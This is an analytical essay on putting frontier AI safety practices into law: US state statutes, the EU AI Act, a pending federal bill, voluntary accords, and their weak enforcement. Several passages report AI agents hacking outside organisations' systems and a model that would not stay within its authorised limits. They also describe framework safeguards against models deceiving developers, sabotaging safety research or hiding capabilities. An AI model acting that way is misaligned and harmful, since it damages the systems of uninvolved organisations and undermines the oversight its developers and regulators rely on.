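# Consolidating safety progress through legal frameworks for frontier AI: mechanisms, precedents and limits

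## What it means to put frontier AI safety practices into law

Frontier AI safety law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to look for severe dangers in those models, reduce them, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Much of what it requires began as company practice. Leading developers wrote policies for assessing risk, tested their models for dangerous capabilities and let some outsiders test them, mostly by choice. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises from an international summit in May 2024. Binding rules soon followed in the European Union, which enacted its AI Act in June 2024, and then in California (September 2025), New York (December 2025) and Illinois (July 2026), which enacted frontier AI laws.

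The American laws stayed close to what the companies already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine state, European and company frameworks and finds that the heavier state proposals failed, while the modest ones, which mirror industry practice, became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that duty. Because these laws demand little new behaviour, their larger effect, if they have one, is to make it harder for companies to abandon their existing practices.

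### Consolidation

A law consolidates a safety practice when the developer can no longer drop the practice at will and a later government can weaken it only by an open legal act, such as a vote to repeal the statute.

The first condition separates binding law from a voluntary commitment. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such, whereas breaching a binding law has legal consequences. In Illinois, for instance, the state attorney general may seek civil penalties from a developer that does not comply. A voluntary commitment can still contain requirements similar to those in law. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to a lawyers' summary of the Illinois law on Mondaq. OpenAI can withdraw the framework at any time, but doing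 so will not remove a state's legal duties once they apply.

The second condition concerns governments, and the type of legal instrument matters. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation, in American usage, is a rule that an agency issues under powers from a statute. (The EU also uses "regulation" for its own directly binding legislation, so the AI Act is formally a regulation although it functions as a statute.) A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those that ratify it. An executive order ranks below all of these, and a US president can sign one alone and a successor can cancel it alone. President Biden's 2023 order on AI attached certain obligations to very large models, and President Trump rescinded it. Changing a federal regulation normally takes public notice and a comment period, while changing a statute takes a vote in the legislature.

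Consolidation therefore comes in degrees, and it can fail even when the law stays the same. If an agency stops checking compliance, or loses the staff who did the checking, a developer may be free to drop the practice. A firmly consolidated practice may also be a bad one, which is why codifying practices too early is a concern.

### Which models the laws cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and most have used a compute threshold, under which the law applies to models whose training took more than a set total of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). (CSIS expands the abbreviation as operations "per second", which measures a machine's speed rather than a total.) The three American states set the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs. Reaching it would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month if each performed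 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and is used to identify models with "systemic risk". Its regulators can also designate smaller models. CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models than any current state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The American laws focus on catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines largely by the potential for more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. They also reserve their heaviest duties for large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

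One reason to base a legal threshold on training compute is its link to performance on benchmark tests, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. The Harvard JOLT Digest lists other possible measures, including benchmark scores, revenue and numbers of users. The main problem with a fixed threshold in a statute is that it becomes outdated unless someone changes it. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a rate equal to tenfold growth in roughly 17 months. In its own database, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the cutoff rises as training compute grows.

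It is hard to establish how many models already exceed 10^26. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say "a handful" and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 but only two with estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Opus figure speculative, and its reasoning allows a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which falls on both sides of the legal threshold. Epoch's more recent summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

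The public record thus supports two fairly solid cases and one doubtful one. The true number in December 2026 is very probably higher, because the list is old and developers often don't publish their compute figures. Epoch gives no figure for several models, including OpenAI's o3. The missing figures also matter for enforcement, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a model falls under the law and have to rely on the developer's own count.

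### The rules in force and the bill in Congress

At the start of December 2026, the EU and the American states had four sets of binding rules with compute thresholds, but only the EU's and California's were operating. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions starting later, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The central document in all four is the safety framework, a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models.

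| Jurisdiction and law | Date in force | Compute threshold | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 10^25 FLOPs, or designation by regulators | Assess and reduce systemic risks; a code of practice gives the detail |
| California: SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10^26 FLOPs | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents |
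| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10^26 FLOPs | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 10^26 FLOPs | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |

In his survey of American rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. At the federal level, he found voluntary arrangements and several bipartisan proposals, none of which had become law.

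The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed of those proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the introduction to June, apparently confusing the bill with its predecessor, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan had released that 269-page discussion draft on 4 June without filing it as a bill. They then divided the draft and put its rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, likewise describes the act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader package.

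The confusion matters in practice because the two texts differ. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no expiry clause. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 but defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, and a "very large" developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. A company could therefore be large under the federal bill but not under state law.

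Another odd feature of the bill's compute threshold is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years and would have to take account of advances in efficiency. But if better algorithms made a dangerous model possible with less than 10^26 FLOPs, only Congress could bring that model within the law.

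The bill was still pending at the beginning of December. It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, by Crowell & Moring's count, and Obernolte had said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Among other changes, her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends in early January 2027, so the proposal will probably have to be reintroduced under the new Democratic majorities.

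### Procedures, outcomes and institutions

To put safety into law, a legislature can require a procedure, such as writing and publishing a plan, or an outcome, such as keeping risk below some level. It can also set up an institution with powers of its own. One statute may do all three, but they give different protection and fail in different ways.

The state laws mostly set procedures. CSIS found the same four duties in every framework it compared: adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess the model's risks, and take measures against them. Officials can check much of this without judging how dangerous the model is. They can see, for example, whether the framework is on the company's website and whether an incident report arrived within 72 hours. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends mandated transparency as the right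 starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The pace of change is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it does less to answer the objection that a developer can comply in full by publishing a weak plan and following it.

An outcome rule tries to close that gap by asking whether the risk is in fact low enough. The FRONTIER Act contains the clearest American attempt, a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet it if they are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of both into account. In symbols, with benefits b of probability p and harms h of probability q, the natural reading is

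Σ p·b > Σ q·h

This definition weighs risk against benefit and sets no fixed ceiling on risk. In a hypothetical case, a developer expects $50 billion in benefits from a model and puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A model with the same danger but only $5 billion in expected benefits would fail. More useful models are therefore allowed to carry more risk, which gives developers an incentive to be optimistic about usefulness. The definition also leaves open how to assign a monetary value to deaths, or how to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Under the bill, private verification organisations would propose methods for judging whether safeguards are adequate, and the Under Secretary would decide whether those methods were good enough to earn a licence.

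The standard also binds developers less directly than its wording suggests. The bill would fine developers for breaching duties such as hiring a verifier, giving it access and answering its reports, but no clause fines them simply for falling short of the acceptable level. A verifier, by contrast, would lose its licence if models it had verified missed the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Later regulations could make corrective action compulsory, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside such an emergency, much of the outcome rule would operate through further procedures.

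The choice of institution to apply any such standard matters a good deal. The states have mostly given the work to existing bodies. In California the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and New York's law provides for an office inside the Department of Financial Services (KPMG, 2026). Illinois relies on its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Using existing bodies is quick and cheap, but none of them was set up to regulate AI, and judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate requires far more expertise than receiving a report. The FRONTIER Act would go further by creating a dedicated office with power to write rules and license verifiers. This office could adjust its requirements as models change, without waiting for a new statute. But it would also depend on appointments and budgets, and a government that disliked its work could leave posts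 vacant without asking the legislature to repeal anything.

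## Why voluntary safety commitments weaken

Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will keep their safety practices without a legal requirement. An extra month of testing before release delays a developer's product and costs it money, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to rivals that did not pay for it. A company may sincerely want every developer to do this testing and still find it more profitable to skip its own. This creates a commitment problem, in which the company's promise to keep testing is hard to believe and hard to keep.

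### A two-developer example

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard. The table shows what each gains, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A drops it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a safeguard. If B keeps it, A gets 3 points by keeping it too and 5 by dropping it, perhaps because A then reaches the market first. If B drops it, A gets 0 points by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A does better by dropping it in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore drop the safeguard and get 1 point each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers promise each other beforehand to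 keep the safeguard, the points don't change, so each still does better by dropping it.

A penalty changes the numbers. Let p be the chance that an authority detects the drop, and F the fine. Dropping the safeguard then costs pF on average, and against a rival that keeps its safeguard, a developer does better to keep its own when

5 − pF < 3, which means pF > 2

An expected penalty between 1 and 2 deters a developer whose rival has already dropped the safeguard, since following would gain it only 1, but not a developer whose rival still keeps the safeguard, since dropping it first would gain 2. One company then keeps the safeguard while the other profits from dropping it. Both keep it only if the expected penalty is above 2.

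The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. The fine must exceed 4 if the authorities detect half of all drops, and 20 if they detect one in ten. A law with large fines and no inspectors can therefore deter less than one with moderate fines and regular checks.

The example leaves out several things that could lead a developer to keep its safeguard without any law. One is that developers face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and B permanently drops its safeguard if A drops its own. Dropping the safeguard then gains A 2 in the first year and loses it 2 in every later year, so A does better to keep it as long as A values each year at more than half the year before. This deterrent works only if B can see what A has done. It also works poorly if A expects this year's leader to stay ahead permanently, because the later years then matter little.

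Customers may also punish a developer they no longer trust by leaving, and employees may do so by resigning or talking to the press. These penalties depend on somebody finding out what the developer did. Even then, staff pressure doesn't always succeed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

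The most important omission may be the developer's own losses from a disaster it causes. If dropping the safeguard adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster in which the developer would lose 300 units, the expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain of 2, and no fine is necessary. But a company counts only its own losses, which cannot exceed what it has. If society would lose 3,000 units and the company only 100, the company's expected loss is 1, so it still gains by dropping the safeguard. The possible gains are also very large now. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

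How strong these other pressures are is an empirical question, and the record of past commitments gives a partial answer.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and other companies joined later. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and reporting publicly on what models can do.

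*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most systematic check on these commitments. It scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, with an average of a little over half. The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each scored at least 60 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

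These scores measure visible compliance and may understate actual compliance, since a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. They also cover only one point in time, so they show that companies carried out their promises unevenly, but not whether any of them had once done more and then stopped. It is somewhat encouraging for voluntary commitments that the companies with the most dangerous models mostly scored higher than the rest. Those companies also received the most public attention, which fits the idea that concern for reputation leads companies to keep their promises when the public is watching.

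The study's more damaging finding is that the commitments were poorly designed. Their wording often left unclear what a company had to do, and nobody set up a way to monitor companies' progress or report it to the public. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain from public information what the companies had done to fulfil their promises. In the terms of the example, a company that broke a commitment was unlikely to be detected and faced no fine.

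Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds above which they would regard a model's risk as intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below those thresholds, but each company chose its own. CSIS places the Seoul text among the lightest-touch of the nine frameworks it compared and thinks that it probably reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. CSIS also found no protection for whistleblowers in the text, although most of the other frameworks had some.

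CSIS cautions against assuming that companies endorse a light framework in bad faith. It suggests they may simply want the flexibility to fit safety measures to their own products and business models. That is plausible, since a rule that suits one developer's models may well suit another's badly. But the same flexibility lets a company relax a measure when a rival pulls ahead.

### Have developers walked back their promises?

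Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants a federal law on frontier AI, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the three leading developers have all "walked back or worked around" their own promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it. ARI gives no examples and does not name the developers. It presumably means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the claim fits some of them better than others.

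Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy relies instead on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and published assessments, called Risk Reports.

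The table shows the reason for the change. A developer that pauses while its rival continues gets a payoff of 0. There is also a safety argument against pausing alone. If the more careful developers stop and the less careful ones do not, the most capable models will come from the companies with the weakest safeguards, and the careful developers will have less influence over the field. This argument is serious, but any developer that regards itself as more careful than its rivals can use it, and most probably do. It also applies most strongly when the race is close, which is when a pause is likely to harm a developer most and a promise to pause is most useful.

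The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. They include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company could not bring below its thresholds, with no exception for a company without a lead. It is arguable whether the new policy breaks that promise, since Anthropic sets its own thresholds and could say that a model remains within them. No court or regulator is responsible for deciding whether it does.

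OpenAI gave itself a similar exception earlier, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The exception weakens the commitment, though less than removing a pledge would, and reserving the right to relax a safeguard does not mean that OpenAI has relaxed one.

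The case against Google depends more on interpretation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, the document that describes a model's testing and limits, until some weeks later. Google regarded the first release as experimental, while critics thought it was using that label to postpone the reporting it had promised. If the critics are right, Google worked around its commitment but did not walk it back.

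ARI's claim is well supported for Anthropic, partly supported for OpenAI and debatable for Google. The Anthropic and OpenAI exceptions both depend on what competitors do. This would be expected if competition were the main cause of the weakening, and is harder to explain if the companies had merely concluded that particular safeguards were useless.

### The pauses of 2026

The best counterevidence comes from the same two companies. In the summer and autumn of 2026, both stopped some work for safety reasons, although no law required them to.

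After its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

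OpenAI later took larger steps. By 25 September, after further incidents, it had said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Giving up a flagship release is expensive, and in the simple example no developer would do it alone.

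So the example is too pessimistic in at least some conditions. Both companies paused after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. By then the danger was public, and embarrassed customers and possible lawsuits gave the companies more to lose by carrying on. Such a pause is much easier to explain than one prompted by a test that suggests a danger that has not yet appeared, but safety frameworks are mainly supposed to bring about pauses of that latter kind. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision comes closest, since internal tests prompted it, but it also followed a series of real incidents.

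"Without legal compulsion" also needs some qualification. ARI points to two government interventions in June. The Trump administration limited access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and it also requested that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. A company that pauses a few months after such interventions may partly be trying to avoid a harsher one. The public evidence is not enough to separate this motive from the others.

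OpenAI and Anthropic also decided for themselves what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to restart. In August, OpenAI restarted its largest run within weeks, and by late September it was pausing again. That sequence is equally consistent with learning from experience and with restarting too soon, and outsiders had no agreed standard for telling the difference.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and pledged to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that by early December both companies had also published new statements on what AI regulation should look like. Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma have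 good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, since it would raise each one's payoff from 1 to 3. But they also have good reason to want a rule they can easily meet, so their support for regulation in general is weak evidence of how strict a law they would accept.

### The White House Accord

The first collective response was another voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which the companies promise four layers of control:

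- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems are fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

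Trump called the accord "morally binding". His AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. The signatories allowed for future legislation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it now has dates. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set milestones. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's wording of them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its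 board committee meet to review compliance. It is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given day than whether it has been prudent.

These deadlines do not seem to be binding, although LaCasse describes them that way. The accord behind them is "nonbinding" according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and "will aim to" does not express an obligation. LaCasse himself adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, would follow from missing a deadline.

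Weak controls could also pass an audit, because auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what it intends. A weak published plan can satisfy the state laws in much the same way. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government and specifies no single method of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but until those standards exist, two companies could both report a clean audit after very different examinations.

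No one can enforce the accord itself. The auditor works for the company under a contract, and the board committee is part of the company. The White House can apply political pressure, which may be considerable but depends on the president's priorities. Companies also face some indirect legal exposure, because American law forbids them to deceive consumers and investors. A company could get in trouble for falsely claiming to have an independent auditor, but openly announcing that it was leaving the accord would not be deceptive.

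In the example, regular audits raise the chance of detection, but the expected fine remains zero because there is no fine. The audits can still help if their findings become public, since customers, investors and legislators could then penalize the company. But the published text provides for reports to the board, not to the public.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is broader and looser. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that convenes discussions on international affairs, published ten principles on AI at a Buckingham Palace reception. They came from a meeting that King Charles III called at Dumfries House in Scotland in September and the confidential talks that followed.

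Several of the principles bear on frontier safety, calling for prudence at the frontier, AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and human accountability "where stakes are ultimate". Others concern work, education and the environment. The guidelines also acknowledge "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Each principle comes with practical implications. For example, anyone affected by a weighty decision, such as one in health or justice, should be able to appeal to a human if AI played a part in it. This is more specific than the headings, but it would still need a good deal of drafting to become a duty that a regulator could check.

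The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim of the principles "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) explains that they carry no penalties and that no body checks compliance. Thesis9 sees their value as indirect, because campaigners, journalists and politicians can quote them against a company that later acts differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads an international association for safe AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

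Even the indirect route may not work for every company, because it is unclear which ones committed to the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but Ditchley's own announcement says only that their staff took part in developing the principles. OpenAI's George Osborne welcomed the principles on the record, so a critic could fairly hold his company to them. It is doubtful that a company that only sent people to the talks made any promise.

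## Making developers' own safety frameworks legally binding

The simplest way to give a company's safety promises legal force is to let the company keep writing them and fine it for breaking them. California, New York and Illinois all do this with the safety frameworks of large frontier developers. Legislators need little technical knowledge to write such a law, and it adds the fine that was missing from the two-developer example, but the company still decides what to promise.

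### What the California statute requires

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central provision of California's SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it runs only internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

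Because the law requires developers to "comply with" their own safety frameworks, ignoring a framework is now a violation in itself, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived or harmed.

Outsiders can also compare a large developer's framework with what the developer reports doing. When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed where it can do so safely, and it must keep the full version for five years.

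A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section doesn't define "material", and it allows the developer to publish after making the change.

The statute also prohibits frontier developers from materially misleading the public about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

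The act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the penalties in a separate part. A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaking its own framework, failing to publish a required document, making a banned statement or failing to report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover these penalties. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but not face this fine.

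### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied most of this text. The comparison below draws mainly on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the current RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
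| Material change | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Regulator's consent to a change | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

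Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalty amounts and describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. An earlier text of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly penalizes the same acts as California's law, plus failing to obtain the yearly audit. An amendment cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

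New York's wording may be the strictest, because a framework that covers a topic in one vague sentence arguably describes an "approach" but hardly describes anything "in detail". New York's new office for frontier AI can also write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could probably require developers to explain how they chose each threshold. Setting the thresholds itself would be a much bolder use of that power, because the act ties additional requirements to information. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over frameworks.

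### A developer relaxes a safeguard

Suppose a developer's framework defines capability level 3 as the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and says that any model at that level must stay on an isolated network until outside experts have tested its safeguards. A new model reaches level 3 in February, and outside testing would take two months. On 1 March the company amends the framework so that the requirement begins at level 4, the ability to break into a well-defended network from start to finish. It releases the model on 3 March.

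In California the company must publish a transparency report by 3 March summarising the risk assessment and the extent of outside testing. If the amendment is material, which seems clear here, it must publish the new framework and a justification by 31 March. From then on it must follow the weaker rule. New York's law would require the same steps from 2027. Illinois's would require them from 2028 and would also have an outside auditor check that the company had taken them.

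None of the three laws stops the change. No official has to approve it, and the statutes set no standard for a good justification. The company could say that its competitors have no such requirement, provided that was true. The only real limit on its reasoning is the ban on false statements. If the company wrote that level 3 models pose no serious danger when its own tests suggested they do, it would be misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could sue.

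If the company had released the model on 1 March and amended the framework on 3 March, it would have violated its own framework for two days and could owe a penalty. By amending first, it avoids the violation and releases the same model without the test. The text doesn't specify which version binds a developer between an amendment and its publication. A court might apply the last published version, since the duties to publish and to comply are in the same sentence.

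The law therefore consolidates the practice of having a framework, following it and explaining changes to it, but the individual safeguards are much less secure. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but it required the company at most to publish and justify the change. A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document it publishes to meet the statute. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is separate from its older Preparedness Framework. If a company names only one of its policies as its legal framework, it can argue that the others remain voluntary.

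### How large is $1 million?

A company with revenue of $47 billion a year, a plausible figure for a leading developer in 2026, takes in about $89,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in enough to cover the maximum California penalty in roughly 11 minutes. A company that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes about 17 and a half hours.

Whether a penalty deters a breach depends on how it compares with what the company gains from the breach. Suppose that skipping a safeguard brings a release forward and raises the larger company's annual revenue by 0.1%, or $47 million. Ignoring the costs of earning that revenue, the breach would be profitable in California even if detection were certain, unless a court counted at least 48 violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each. In New York or Illinois, 17 violations would be enough, because the maximum rises to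 $3 million for each violation after the first.

It is unclear whether a court would count that many violations, because the penalty clauses don't specify whether a breach that lasts 60 days is one violation or 60. New York's act sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a statement about its ownership, so its drafters could have written a daily penalty for frameworks but did not. The state would probably find it easier to count each released model or each misleading statement as a separate violation.

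The fines alone are therefore unlikely to deter a rich company that sees a large advantage in breaking its framework. A court judgment might still deter it, because business customers and investors would notice a finding that a developer had ignored its own safety rules, but somebody would first have to bring a case.

### Alleged breaches and enforcement since January 2026

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety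 law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model had not shown it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was unambiguous and that OpenAI should have followed the framework or updated it before the release.

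The documents don't clearly settle who was right, but the dispute exposes a problem with company-written rules. OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests that decided whether it applied, and published its interpretation alongside the product. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 gives no instruction for ambiguous frameworks. The law's good-faith exemption covers statements, so sincerely misreading a framework would not formally excuse violating it, though it would presumably reduce the penalty. Even by Calvin's account, OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending the framework first.

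The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Later that month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "beefing up" in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since.

The Hugging Face break-in in July looked like a stronger candidate, but a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. The duty to follow a framework is separate from the duty to report. Frameworks must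 cover internal use and models that get around oversight, so the state could still ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework on such risks. If it has asked, it has not published an answer.

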